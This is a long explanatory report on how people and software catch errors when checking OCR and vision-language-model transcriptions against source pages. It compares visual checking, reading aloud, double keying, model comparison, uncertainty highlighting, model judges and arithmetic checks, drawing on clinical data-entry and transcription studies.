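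Complacency appears mainly when people have several things to do at once. In a 1993 study by Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, people flew a simulated aircraft while an automatic system watched the engines. They noticed far fewer of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. When watching the engines was their only task, they noticed failures very efficiently whether its reliability was constant or varied. This suggests that a checker who only compares text may be less at risk than one who also fixes the layout, adds headings and enters dates in a catalogue. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and report that simple practice does not remove it.

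Conclusions about deference to machines come largely from studies of cockpits and control rooms. For text, the nearest evidence is *QE4PE*, in which professional translators left some planted errors in place. It shows that experts miss errors in the output of accurate systems, but it doesn't show that they miss them because they trust the system, since they might have missed the same errors in a colleague's work. In Google's post-editing study, editors changed GPT-4's paragraphs more often than those by human translators, which doesn't look like deference to the machine.

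It is also hard to say how much checking a task needs. Suppose that comparing a line takes five seconds, that one line in 100 is wrong and that the checker misses 30% of the errors. Each error they find then costs

100 × 5 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 714 seconds, or about 12 minutes

If one line in 1,000 is wrong, finding each error takes about two hours. These figures are invented, and a real checker would probably miss a larger share of the errors when they are rarer. Skimming would be reasonable for a search index, where a wrong word does little harm, but careless for the names of prisoners in a police file. Skimming becomes automation bias when the checker relaxes because the software is good, without considering how much harm an error would do.

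Trust is most likely to mislead when accuracy varies within a collection. The best VLM on Gardella and colleagues' Uruguayan reports, for example, did well on most pages and failed badly on a few. A checker who starts with twenty good pages learns to trust the software, even though the next page may be one of the failures. The checker would notice a page that collapsed into repeated words, but might miss one where the model had filled several gaps with sensible prose.

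Checkers also overestimate the software's accuracy, because they learn about its errors only by catching them. Suppose the software gets 20 lines wrong in every 1,000 and a checker catches 12 of the first 20. The error rate then appears to be 1.2% instead of 2%. If the checker relaxes and catches only 8 of the next 20, the rate appears to have fallen to 0.8%. Someone looking only at the corrections couldn't tell whether the software had improved or the checking had got worse.

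## Which ways of comparing a copy with its source catch the most errors?

A checker who reads a line of transcription and then glances at the scan is looking for agreement and usually finds it. Other procedures organise the comparison differently, and some leave most of it to a program. The best tests of these procedures come from medical research, where staff have long copied paper forms into databases. The forms hold mostly numbers and single letters, so they differ a good deal from a page of prose, but they are useful for studying plausible errors. If a patient circled 4 and the typist entered 3, the neighbouring entries seldom reveal the mistake. Most errors on such forms are therefore like "6 May" in the letter about the chairs, in that a checker can rarely find them without looking at the source.

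### Looking back and forth

In the simplest method, one person reads a passage of the copy, finds the same passage in the source and decides whether the two match. This gives the checker the evidence that the copy alone lacks, but every other cause of missed errors remains.

Barchard and Pace (*Preventing human error*, 2011) randomly assigned 195 students to three ways of copying 30 data sheets into a computer. One group typed the data once, another typed it once and then checked the entries by eye against the sheets, and the third typed it twice while a program listed the places where the two versions differed. The students who checked by eye left about 31 times as many errors as those who typed twice, and did not do significantly better than those who didn't check at all. Two thirds of the students who checked by eye ended up with a wrong value for coefficient alpha, a measure of how closely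 related the items of a questionnaire are, and some were off by more than 0.40.

Checking by eye did very badly here, but these students were checking their own typing, and someone who has misread a sheet once may well misread it the same way again. A person checking a machine's work didn't make the original mistake, so they should do better, though we can't tell from this experiment by how much.

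### Reading aloud

Two people can share the comparison. In the Japanese version of this method, one person reads the typed data aloud from a printout or screen while the other follows on the original form and stops when the two documents differ. Neither person has to find their place again after each line or remember one document while looking at the other. The pair also can't skim, because one of them has to say every word.

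Reading aloud doesn't prevent priming, because the listener still hears the wrong version just before looking at the right one. It can also hide errors, because the reader may say "hall" where the copy has "hail", much as people reading sentences aloud drop one "the" when it is doubled. And the listener can't hear the difference between "mail" and "male", or notice a missing comma, unless the reader spells out the words and reads out the punctuation.

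*A comparison of error detection rates* (Kawado, Hinotsu and colleagues, 2003) compared two ways of finding typing errors, using 560 forms from Japan's kidney transplant registry. Operators typed the forms once, and others then looked for errors by reading aloud or by typing the data again.

| Method | Who did the checking | Share of errors caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typing the data again | A different operator | 88.3% |
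| Typing the data again | The same operator | 69.0% |
| Reading aloud | A different operator | 59.5% |
| Reading aloud | The same operator | 39.9% |

With either method, a fresh person caught about 20 percentage points more of the errors than the original typist did. These shares are out of the 358 errors found in 104,720 fields. If every method missed some errors, the true rates are a little lower.

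Smaller studies disagree about how well reading aloud works. In *Double entry and read aloud identify more errors than visual checking* (2011), people who read aloud left an average of 1.14 errors in 680 entries. That was close to the 0.47 left by people who typed everything twice (double entry) and far below the 12.42 left by people who checked by eye. But *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2015) found that, compared with double entry, pairs reading aloud left about five times as many errors, and checking by eye and reading aloud alone each left at least twice as many.

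In the largest of these studies, *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods* (2019), Barchard, Freeman and colleagues asked 412 students to find and correct errors planted in 20 already-typed data sheets. Double entry was again the most accurate by a wide margin. People reading aloud alone often did substantially better than pairs, and beat people checking by eye on one type of data, so the case for reading aloud over careful checking by eye is weak. Checking by eye was much closer to double entry in 2015 than in 2011, which suggests that the 31-fold gap is extreme.

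### Double keying

In double keying, two people type the same source without seeing each other's work. A program lists every place where the two versions differ, and someone settles each difference by looking at the source. Medical researchers call this double entry, a term that also covers one person typing everything twice.

When two typists transcribe the same source and a program compares their versions, neither typist has to notice an error. If the first misreads the 8 in "8 May" as a 6 and the second reads it correctly, the program adds the date to its list of differences, though a reader would have missed the error.

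The method also removes several of the influences that sway a checker:

- The second typist hasn't seen the first version, so it can't prime her.
- She can't approve a line without reading it, because she has to type it.
- It doesn't matter to her that errors are rare or that the first version is usually right, since she isn't looking for errors.
- The program compares the versions without expecting them to agree.

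Two typists can still make the same mistake. Both bring the same knowledge of English to a faint page, so both may type "branch" where it has "brunch". *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* shows how easily people can forget this. The two versions differed on about 0.02% to 2.12% of entries across four research sites, and after staff had corrected the differences, the study put the final error rate at 0%. That figure means only that no known disagreements remained, because the comparison could not detect an entry that both typists got wrong in the same way.

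If typists' errors were unrelated, this would hardly matter. Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, pooled error rates from papers published between 1978 and 2008:

| How staff got the data into the database | Pooled error rate | Range, in errors per 10,000 fields |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Looking it up in medical records | 6.57% | 70 to 2,784 |
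| Scanning forms and reading them by machine | 0.74% | 2 to 358 |
| Typing it once | 0.29% | 4 to 650 |
| Typing it twice | 0.14% | 4 to 33 |

At the single-entry rate, two unrelated typists would both get a field wrong with a probability of

0.0029 × 0.0029 ≈ 0.0000084, or about 0.0008%

The pooled rate for double entry is more than 150 times that. Some of the excess must come from fields that are hard for everybody, and some from mistakes people make when they resolve differences between the two entries. Some is probably an artefact of the comparison, because the two rates come from different studies, most of which had no control group. Garza and colleagues also note that the method of counting errors can change a rate by a factor of two or more.

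Double entry also looks much less effective in the review than in the experiments. It halves the error rate in the review, whereas a fresh typist in Kawado and colleagues' study caught almost nine errors in ten. The experiments are better evidence about the method itself because they compared different methods on the same material. The review may be closer to what happens in a working office, but a trial team that pays for double entry could also differ from other teams in many ways.

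### Settling the disagreements

The list of differences is useful only if somebody checks each one against the source. When students in Barchard and colleagues' 2019 experiment made errors with double entry, it was always by making the two versions match, sometimes by adding a new error. Once the versions agreed, the program no longer flagged the errors. The researchers suggest telling people to match the original sheet instead of the other version, and perhaps giving the job to a new person.

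Garza and colleagues define double entry as two people typing independently and a third, the adjudicator, resolving any discrepancies. The adjudicator hasn't committed to either reading. They also see both readings, such as a 6 and an 8, so they know the readers disagreed. A checker with a single transcription doesn't have that information. Having it should reduce the priming, though none of these experiments measured that.

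An adjudicator can compare more than two versions. *Double-check the data you enter* (Lind, 2011), guidance for scientists who share data, recommends at least two transcribers and preferably more. A third transcription may expose an error that the first two share. If two typists wrote "branch" and a third wrote "brunch", the word goes on the adjudicator's list. A majority vote saves time on typing slips, because two people are unlikely to make the same one in the same place. But when transcribers disagree about a name or a faint word, somebody needs to look at the page, because the majority may well have guessed.

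One of the transcribers can be a machine. For *A Nationwide Evaluation of the Prevalence of Human Papillomavirus in Brazil*, health workers typed questionnaires into an online form, and a separate team scanned the paper and had software read the marked answers. When the two versions differed, the paper decided. In the first comparison, they disagreed on 2.67% of answers. The same arrangement would work for a VLM transcription, provided that the typist doesn't see the model's text first. The typist and the model may still share some errors, since both lean towards likely words when the print is unclear. (Two models can also stand in for two typists, with the same reservation.)

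Two typed versions of a document disagree more often on prose than on tick-boxes. *Clinical trial data integrity*, in Applied Clinical Trials, describes a trial in which two rounds of typing turned up 950 errors in 229,152 entries, mainly in the text fields. Two versions of a letter will differ in spacing, dashes and line breaks as well as in words, and an adjudicator who works through hundreds of trivial differences may start to click past them. It helps to have the comparison program ignore differences that don't matter for the project.

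### Collating printed editions

When an old book survives in several printings, its editors also compare the copies word by word and record every difference, a process they call collation. Collating by hand means looking back and forth between the copies or reading them aloud, so it has the same weaknesses as those methods.

In the late 1940s the scholar Charlton Hinman built a machine to compare copies of Shakespeare's First Folio. It superimposed the images of two copies of the same page and showed them alternately, so any letter that differed seemed to flicker or jump. The viewer didn't have to read the text or remember anything. The machine worked only for copies printed from the same setting of type, because otherwise everything on the page would seem to move.

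Someone transcribing a book can compare the transcription with another edition, much as double keying compares the work of two typists. If a VLM turned "rigorously enforced" into "merely enforced", a transcription of a different printing will probably have "rigorously", because the printer never saw the model's output, and a program can list the difference. But printers often set a new edition from an old one and copied its misprints, and authors and editors made deliberate changes. A difference between editions is therefore a reason to check the page, which may match the transcription.

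### Professional review of dictated notes

Hospitals have for years checked machine-transcribed text by something like source comparison. A doctor dictates a note, speech recognition software transcribes it, a professional transcriptionist corrects the text, and the doctor reviews and signs it. Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents*, counted the errors at each stage in 217 notes dictated in 2016 at two American health care organisations. To get a correct text, a student listened to each recording repeatedly and at different speeds.

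| | Software's output | After the transcriptionist | After the doctor signed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Errors | 8,161 | 461 | 328 |
| Errors per 100 words | 7.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Errors involving clinical information | 1,288 | 124 | 85 |
| Errors that could affect care | 468 | 41 | 21 |
| Notes with at least one error that could affect care | 63.6% | 14.7% | 7.8% |

The transcriptionists removed about 94% of the errors, far better than anyone managed in the proofreading experiments with errors of meaning. Wrong numbers often leave a sensible sentence, as when the software turned a 17-year-old patient into a 70-year-old one. "Nonsense" substitutions, such as "neck veins are evaluated" for "follow up in 3 to 5 d", mostly bear no relation to what the doctor said. The transcriptionists, who had the source and were paid to listen to it, corrected both kinds about equally well, cutting number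 errors from 214 to 12 and nonsense errors from 574 to 31.

They left about 10% of the errors in clinical information and 5% of those in ordinary English, so the share of errors that involved clinical information rose from 15.8% to 26.9%. A proofreader who corrects the garbled words causes the same kind of shift, but a much larger one. Most of the remaining errors were omitted or inserted words.

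The results may overstate how well transcriptionists catch errors. The software made a mistake about once every 14 words, so nobody could have trusted it or found errors rare. The student who prepared the correct text could also refer to the transcriptionist's version. If that version contained a plausible mishearing, the student may have heard the same thing, and the error would not have been counted. This kind of priming could affect any study that creates its reference text by correcting someone else's transcript.

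Doctors' review removed fewer than a third of the errors that reached them, though it halved those that could affect care. Some of this reduction came from doctors deleting information from 37 notes rather than noticing errors. Sixteen signed notes still had question marks that transcriptionists had left for the doctor to fill in where they couldn't make out a word, which is direct evidence that some doctors barely read the notes. In three of those notes, the missing word was clinically significant. One signed note had "grown mass" instead of "groin mass", an error the software had made.

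### Distributed Proofreaders

For 25 years, volunteers at Distributed Proofreaders have checked OCR text against page images, one page at a time, to make free e-books for Project Gutenberg. Each book goes through three rounds of proofreading and two of formatting before a volunteer called a post-processor assembles the pages.

Much of Distributed Proofreaders' system is designed to make it easier to look back and forth between the scan and the text. Volunteers see both on one screen, and the *Proofreading Guidelines* tell them to keep the line breaks of the printed page so that the next person can compare line by line. This makes it easier to find the matching place than in a transcription that reflows the text.

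Under a version of the beginners' instructions on the Zenodotus Project's blog (2023), volunteers should also keep the original spelling and, when in doubt, match the page and leave a note for the next proofreader. The rule guards against silent corrections by people, who can change "Antient" to "Ancient" just as a VLM can. The note lets volunteers flag a doubt instead of guessing.

A scanno is a wrong character in OCR text, as in "tahte" for "table". Distributed Proofreaders' *Scanno* defines a stealth scanno as one that leaves a valid word that is not the word on the page. The term covers both clashing and fitting word errors. Underwood (2011), in *The challenges of digital work on early 19c collections*, notes that software reads "soul" as "foul" so often in old books that "soul" would rarely appear in a collection corrected by an ordinary spell-checker. Distributed Proofreaders links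 to lists of common scannos in various languages, which volunteers can use to see which valid words to distrust. These lists help with errors that recur because two letters look alike. They can't help much with a VLM that replaces "rigorously" with "merely", since its next substitution will involve other words.

Distributed Proofreaders' *Common errors proofers find* asks volunteers to inspect dates closely and to double-check every proper name, in case the OCR's "Banks" is really "Bariks" on the page. Without this advice, a volunteer would have no reason to doubt "Banks". The advice directs attention to the words that are hardest to check from the sentence alone, and it applies unchanged to VLM output.

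Distributed Proofreaders has its own typeface. According to the project's *DPCustomMono2 Font*, the value of the older version lay in the "stark distinction" between characters such as 1, l and I. Its successor, DP Sans Mono, makes more characters easy to tell apart. In such a font, a date that the OCR wrote as "l8S4" looks wrong at once. The project's *Proofreading Font Comparison* claims only that the font can help people find mistakes, which is plausible for confusions between similar characters.

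The rounds of proofreading are repeated checks, not double keying. According to Distributed Proofreaders' description of the process, the second volunteer gets the first one's corrected text along with the page image. Even if volunteers missed errors independently, an error that 80% of them miss would have about a 51% chance of surviving all three rounds. Later volunteers also see the same wrong word that misled the earlier ones, in a text with few errors left to find. The later rounds do have advantages, because volunteers need experience to work in them and a new person brings different knowledge to the page.

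Some books get one more check, called smooth reading, in which volunteers read the finished text as if for pleasure and report anything odd. Hutton's *Harrods for Everything* describes a department store catalogue with more than 15,000 illustrations that went out for smooth reading in 2019, nine years after he began preparing it. Smooth reading is copy-only proofreading, so it can find clashing words and missing lines but not a wrong price.

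### Estimating the errors that remain

After two people have checked the same transcription, the overlap between their lists gives an estimate of how many errors both of them missed. Suppose that Anna finds 24 errors, Ben finds 20, and 16 appear on both lists. Of the 20 errors that Ben found, Anna caught 16, or 80%. If she caught 80% of all the errors, and she found 24, the total must be 24 ÷ 0.8, or 30. In general:

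estimated total = Anna's errors × Ben's errors ÷ shared errors = 24 × 20 ÷ 16 = 30

Together they found 24 + 20 − 16 = 28 different errors, so about two remain. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking the fish in one catch and counting the marked fish in a second catch.

The calculation is valid only if Anna and Ben work separately, from clean copies. If Ben can see Anna's marks, he will mark too many of the same errors, and the estimate will be too low. The estimate is also rough when the numbers are small. With 14 shared errors instead of 16, the estimated total would be about 34.

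The more serious problem is that some errors are hard for everybody to catch. Suppose a transcription contains 40 errors, 20 easy and 20 hard. Anna and Ben each catch 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, and their misses are otherwise unrelated.

| | Easy errors | Hard errors | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In the text | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Found by Anna | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| Found by Ben | 18 | 6 | 24 |
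| Found by both | 16.2 | 1.8 | 18 |
| Found by at least one | 19.8 | 10.2 | 30 |

The estimate is 24 × 24 ÷ 18 = 32, which suggests that only two errors remain. In fact ten remain, nearly all of them hard to find. Both checkers find the same easy errors, and this overlap makes them look more thorough than they are, so the estimate is best read as a minimum. If Anna and Ben both work without the source, the estimate covers only errors that can be noticed from the copy alone.

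In Zhou and colleagues' study, two trained people independently marked errors in 33 of the notes. They found 329 between them, of which 171 appeared on both lists, so their separate totals must add up to 500 (329 + 171). If each found about 250, the estimated total, including errors both missed, is 250 × 250 ÷ 171, or about 365, and the pair together found 90% of them. Zhou and colleagues also report that each annotator missed an average of 21.7% of what the other had marked, which would put the total nearer 345. Although both were looking specifically for errors, they agreed on only about half of what they found. Most of the errors that only one of them marked were minor changes to ordinary English words, and some may have been differences of opinion about what counts as an error.

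The estimate doesn't work for successive rounds like those of Distributed Proofreaders, because the second volunteer can't find an error that the first has already fixed. A different formula uses the drop from one round to the next. If both rounds catch the same share of the errors in front of them, then

estimated total = (first round)² ÷ (first round − second round)

With 20 corrections in the first round and 4 in the second, the formula gives an estimate of 20² ÷ (20 − 4) = 25 errors in total, so one would remain. But the second volunteer may have found only 4 because they were less attentive. If the text really had 30 errors, they caught 4 of the remaining 10 and left 6. The formula always treats a low count in the last round as a sign of a clean text, even when the reader was tired.

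### Cost, and when to pay it

Double entry usually takes longest. In Kawado and colleagues' study, it took 74.8 hours, or about 8 minutes a form, compared with 57.9 hours, or about 6 minutes a form, for reading aloud. *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* also found it the slowest of four methods. Three earlier studies had the same result, but another had found it the fastest. *A quantifiable alternative to double data entry* (2000) notes that researchers had not agreed on how to measure its cost or benefit.

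The gap is probably wider for transcription than for forms, since a page has more to type. Suppose, using invented but reasonable speeds, that people read aloud at 150 words a minute and a typist manages 40. Reading a 300-word page aloud would take two people 2 minutes, or 4 minutes of work in total. Typing the page would take 7.5 minutes and settling the differences perhaps another minute, so double keying would take 8.5 minutes of work, about twice as much.

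The benefit of the extra time depends on the software's accuracy. If it gets 1% of words wrong, 100 pages contain 300 errors. At Kawado and colleagues' detection rates for a fresh person, reading aloud would leave about 120 of them and double keying about 35. The additional 7.5 hours would remove about 86 more errors, at roughly 5 minutes each. If the software gets only 0.1% of words wrong, removing each additional error would take about 52 minutes. The detection rates come from forms and may not hold for prose, but typing everything again clearly becomes harder to justify for ordinary text as software improves.

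Double-keying only part of a collection is often better. In a vaccine trial in the Philippines, described in *The data management of a phase III efficacy trial*, staff double-keyed every form from the children in the main study and typed the rest once. An archive could double-key the names, dates and numbers in its files and check the running prose by eye.

Checking a sample can show where the effort should go. For *The Stroke Outcomes Study 2 (SOS2)*, researchers retyped 10% of their data and found an error rate of 9.6%. Four fifths of the errors came from a single psychiatric interview, because its scores had to be copied by hand from a 32-page schedule to a score sheet. The team then checked that form for all the remaining patients. Transcription checkers can similarly double-key a random sample of pages and see whether the errors cluster in tables, footnotes or pages that one typist produced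 with a worn ribbon. The sample also measures the software's accuracy without relying on what checkers happen to notice.

Some errors also don't matter much. In four trials of a drug against intestinal worms, *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry* found that double entry reduced mistakes but had little effect on how the researchers rated the drug. Most wrong words in a search index over a million pages are likely to matter just as little, and checking a sample is enough. A novel for general readers can be checked against the page a few times, and if another edition exists, collating the transcription with it takes little extra work. Drug doses, accounts and lists of prisoners justify double keying with a separate adjudicator, because each entry matters by itself and the surrounding text would not reveal a mistake. Faded or handwritten material justifies it too,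 because the main risk is that a checker will misread the page the same way the software did, and a third transcriber may be the only person who reads it differently.

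## Can software point the checker to plausible errors?

Double keying is slow because people retype everything, including the many words that the software read correctly. A program that picked out the doubtful words would save most of that time. But it would be of little use unless it also found wrong words that fit the sentence, because people already notice strings like "cbairs".

### Comparing two systems

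A program can compare the output of two transcription systems, as it would the work of two typists, and list the words on which they differ. Yi (2026), in *Double Triangle Annotation*, tried this on French medical directories from 1887 to 1906, which list doctors' names, addresses and consulting hours. Two vision-language models (VLMs) from different companies transcribed each entry. The program accepted the readings on which they agreed, and a person decided the rest by checking the page. A second pair of models and a second person did the same, and a reviewer resolved the differences between the two results.

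On a test page of about 380 fields, the four models got 4.4% to 14.1% of the words wrong, while the final text had 0.3% wrong. In a larger run, models agreed on more than 85% of 13,595 fields, which left about 2,000 for people to look at.

As with two typists, the method works only if the two systems make different mistakes. If the errors of Yi's first pair were unrelated, both would misread the same word with a probability of

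0.087 × 0.044 ≈ 0.004

or about one word in 260, and the chance that both produce the *same* wrong reading is lower still. But two errors survived on the test page, and in both cases paired models had made the same mistake.

One page is too little to show how common shared errors are. *Combining Synthetic and Real Data for Low-Resource Historical OCR* (2026) gives a better idea, using 753 images of words in Manchu, the language of China's last imperial dynasty. Two VLMs and a character-level recogniser misread 28, 32 and 34 words. If their errors had been unrelated, there would have been a one in twenty chance of all three misreading even one of the same words. In fact, all three gave the same wrong reading for six words. They disagreed on 67 others, so a person who settled those correctly would have fixed 22 of the best system's 28 errors by looking at only 9% of the words. Comparing the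 systems' readings would not have revealed the other six errors, because all three agreed on them.

Systems share more errors when the context favours a wrong reading. Cheng and colleagues generated pictures of misspelt signs, and three vision-language models gave the same answer for 474 of 781 pictures, but 18 of those answers were wrong. A fourth model, added as a check, accepted all 18 wrong answers and rejected 165 correct ones, so the share of wrong answers among those accepted rose from 3.8% to 5.8%.

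Language models also share errors outside transcription. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed on a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A person who looks up every disagreement can still find a correct answer that voting discards because only a minority of models gave it.

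Multiple-choice tests supply tempting wrong answers, so the 60% and 87% figures won't carry over to transcription, but the link with accuracy might. Yi expects the method to improve as models do, because they will agree more often and leave fewer disagreements for people to settle. If better models also make more similar mistakes, comparing them will miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

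Yi's safeguard is to also send a person a random sample of the readings the systems agree on. The sample has to be fairly large. The three Manchu systems agreed on 686 words, and six of those readings were wrong, so a random sample of 100 would have a 39% chance of containing no errors.

### Pairing a VLM with an OCR engine

An engine that works from letter shapes should share fewer errors with a VLM. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, traditional engines never restored a scrambled word. So where a model corrects "avejas" to "abejas", an engine will often keep the original spelling, and the program will list the difference. Karamolegkou and colleagues ran five VLMs and two engines on the same pages, and only 13 of 17,232 Greek words were misread by all seven. In Arabic, which was much harder, all seven misread 946 of 32,892 words.

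The drawback is that the transcriptions can disagree on many words. Yi gave up on OCR engines after a pilot because their output was too noisy to compare. On the Uruguayan reports that Gardella and colleagues studied, the best VLM got a median of 5% of words wrong, and the four OCR engines got 22% to 62% wrong. At those rates, even the best engine would differ from the VLM on roughly 50 to 80 words of a 300-word page, and the VLM would usually be right. A checker who has chosen the VLM's reading forty times in a row may choose it the next time without looking.

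If the program ignored differences where the engine's reading is not a word, it would hide silent corrections of words like "avejas", which the engine is there to expose. Training the engine on similar documents is a better way to reduce false alarms. In Greek, the trained engine Kraken got a median of 11.7% of words wrong, fewer than any of the five VLMs. The program can also safely ignore differences that don't show on the page. *OCR-EDR* (2026), which describes a system for diagnosing and repairing OCR errors, notes that two different codes can represent the same visible content, as often happens with formulas.

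### Highlighting uncertain words

A program can colour the words to which the model gave low probabilities. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a study of people checking a language model's answers, uses a typical display. For each word, the program averages the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities and calculates

uncertainty = 1 − exp(average log probability)

It then shades the word red, darker for higher uncertainty, and readers can set the level at which shading begins.

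Averaging uncertainty across a word's tokens can understate the model's doubt about one of them. If a model writes a surname in three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the average uncertainty for the whole name is 0.38, although the uncertainty for the last token is 0.7.

A bigger problem is that a model can be confident and wrong. In the earlier smudged-scan example, the page had "hail", but the context put "hall" ahead by 32 to 1. The model writes "hall" with a probability of about 97%, so the display leaves it unshaded. The display may also shade a correctly transcribed surname because the name is rare. *HalLoc* (2025), which covers VLM errors in general, warns that token probabilities often match actual error rates poorly.

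A program could instead mark words that the model would have written even without the image. Karamolegkou and colleagues' measurements suggest that this method would need tuning for each model and language. In Arabic, the image contributed less to wrong whole words than to small misreadings in all three models they measured, but in Greek the reverse was true for one model.

Developers can also train a model to mark text it cannot read. He, Zhang and colleagues, in *Seeing is Believing?*, trained one to do this on damaged images of identity cards, receipts and invoices. In one example, something covers the second digit of a carbohydrate figure on a food label. An ordinary VLM answered "54.1g", while the trained model gave the 5, a marker for the hidden digit, and ".1g". The trained model scored about 28 percentage points higher than GPT-4o on answering without invented content. This training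 helps when text is damaged, but not when a model rewrites text that is clearly printed.

OCRerrcr, described in *Common Corpus* (2025), marks likely OCR errors from the text alone, without using the model's confidence. Like a person proofreading without the scan, it can't detect a wrong word that fits the context. Another approach is to recheck characters that look alike, such as S and 5 or B and 8. *Improving OCR Accuracy Through Multi-Classifier Verification of Visually Similar Characters* (2026) found that 169 of 314 errors by three recognition systems were of a type that such a check could correct. The rest included missing characters, extra characters and "rn" read as "m". The check also couldn't correct a whole-word substitution such as "merely" for "rigorously".

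Highlights have to help people as well as mark the right words. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested highlights with 30 programmers using an AI system that suggests code. Highlighting the tokens with the lowest probabilities was no better than highlighting nothing. Programmers finished faster and made more targeted changes when the highlights marked tokens that a separate model predicted they would edit. A highlighter for transcriptions could be trained on past corrections in the same way, but those would mostly be of errors that checkers notice. Errors from double-keyed pages would make better training material.

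Some evidence suggests that people neglect what a machine leaves unmarked. In a 2004 study by Eugenio Alberdi and others, when a computer aid failed to mark a cancer on a mammogram, people using the aid were less likely to spot the cancer than people reading without it. *QE4PE* showed that highlights helped translators, but it did not show whether translators neglected unmarked errors.

An invented example shows how the two can cancel out. Suppose a text has 100 errors, and a checker without highlights finds 70. Highlights cover 60 of the errors, and the checker finds 90% of those. If they now find only 40% of the other 40, the total is

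0.9 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 70

so the highlights have gained nothing. The errors left over are also worse than before, since the next reader will have even less reason to suspect them.

### Showing each line beside its image

A checker comparing a transcription with its source has to find the matching place and remember one version while looking at the other. A program can remove most of this work by cutting the scan into lines and showing each line directly above its transcription.

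Cropping certainly helps models. When Cheng and colleagues gave four VLMs only the small area around each misspelt word, the models wrote the usual spelling far less often:

| Model | Usual spelling, whole picture | Usual spelling, crop only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.6% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.0% | 2.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.2% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, with reasoning | 44.4% | 7.6% |

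The crops were also enlarged where necessary, so the missing surroundings may not explain all of the drop. We shouldn't expect the same from people, because a checker looking at a strip still sees the transcription underneath, which primes them, unless the program hides it until they have read the strip or typed any names and numbers.

If the program makes the strips by starting from the transcription and looking for each line on the page, a paragraph that the model left out will have no strip. If it starts from the page, that paragraph shows up as strips with no matching transcription, which are hard to miss. The checker also needs a quick way back to the full page, since a faint word may be readable only by comparing it with clearer instances elsewhere.

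For numbers, a program can show a grid of scanned images of every character that the software read as an 8. A misread 6 stands out by its shape, so the checker doesn't have to read anything. This requires the position of each character, which OCR engines usually supply and vision-language models often don't.

### A second model as checker

Asking a VLM whether the transcription matches the page would be convenient, but the model may follow the transcription, as jurors do with a police transcript of an unclear recording.

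In *The Legal OCR Trust Gap*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Mahfouz audited a similar arrangement used in contract review, where a VLM gets both the page image and an OCR transcript. Two small models answered 217 questions about commercial contracts. With an accurate transcript, their scores rose by 10.6 and 30.4 percentage points. When Mahfouz changed three characters in clauses containing numbers, the scores rose by almost as much, 10.1 and 29.5 points. He concludes that the models treated the altered transcript as authoritative, but the scores alone don't fully support this because they don't show how often a model repeated an altered figure.

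For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the accurate transcript corrected 34 answers that the model had got wrong from the image. It also made 11 correct answers wrong, so a transcript can mislead a model even without planted errors. Results also varied by document. On scanned forms, the accurate transcript lowered the score by 5.2 points, and the models ignored a scrambled one.

It is safer to have the second model transcribe the page without seeing the first version, and let an ordinary program compare the two. *Consensus Entropy* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested this design against having models judge a transcription, using 1,000 PDF pages that people had scored for accuracy. Each method sorted the pages into four bands of quality and was scored by F1, which combines how many pages a method finds in each band with how many of its choices are right (100 is perfect). With the same three models, judging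 gave F1 scores of 36 to 40 and blind transcription gave 48 to 51.

The gap was widest on pages with moderate faults. In the second-best band, the judges scored 18 to 23 and the comparison scored about 40. On the best pages, the judges did as well or better. This is roughly the pattern to expect if the judges tended to approve whatever they saw. Even 51 is a modest score, and it applies to whole pages, so the checker still has to find the wrong word.

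A model judge also tends to approve mistakes it would make itself. Kim and colleagues found that model judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same company. Giving the judge an independent reading may help a little. In *Two-Token Features and Small-Large Ensembles for VLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), adding an OCR engine's reading raised a large judge's detection score from 0.264 to 0.303. The prompt described that reading as a signal, not as the truth.

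The least promising version gives a language model only the text and asks it to correct errors. When Karamolegkou and colleagues tried this, it significantly improved the output of four of seven systems in Greek but made the output of six of seven worse in Arabic. A model that can't see the image can change "cbairs" to "chairs", but it can also replace an odd word that was correct.

### Totals, check digits and dates

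Some documents contain information that lets a program check the transcription without the scan. Suppose the letter about the chairs had asked for delivery on Friday 8 May 2026. A program could flag the misreading "Friday 6 May 2026", because 6 May is a Wednesday that year, but it would miss "Friday 1 May 2026", because 1 May is a Friday. A program can also add up the lines of an invoice and compare the result with the printed total, though it can't tell which figure is wrong, and two errors may cancel out.

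Check digits are more reliable because they are designed to catch errors. In a 13-digit ISBN, the number that identifies a book, the digits are multiplied alternately by 1 and 3, and the results must add up to a multiple of 10. For 978-0-306-40615-7 the sum is 100. If the software reads the 8 as a 6, the sum is 98 and the program rejects the number. Any single wrong digit fails, because it changes the sum by between 1 and 9, or by three times that, and none of these amounts is a multiple of 10. But swapping neighbouring digits that differ by five changes the sum by exactly 10, so "40165" in place of "40615" would pass.

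When transcribed figures don't add up to the transcribed total, a person should check the original page rather than let software correct the mismatch, because the clerk may have added wrongly. If a vision-language model silently corrects the clerk's total, the figures agree and an arithmetic check misses the change.

Checks like these can also catch errors that are already in the scan. In 2013 a German construction company scanned a building plan on a Xerox machine, and the copy gave three rooms the same area, 14.13 square metres. On the original, two of them were 21.11 and 17.42. People noticed the error because the rooms were plainly different sizes. David Kriesel, a computer scientist, investigated the fault and published his findings that August. He also found a table of costs in which some sixes had become eights.

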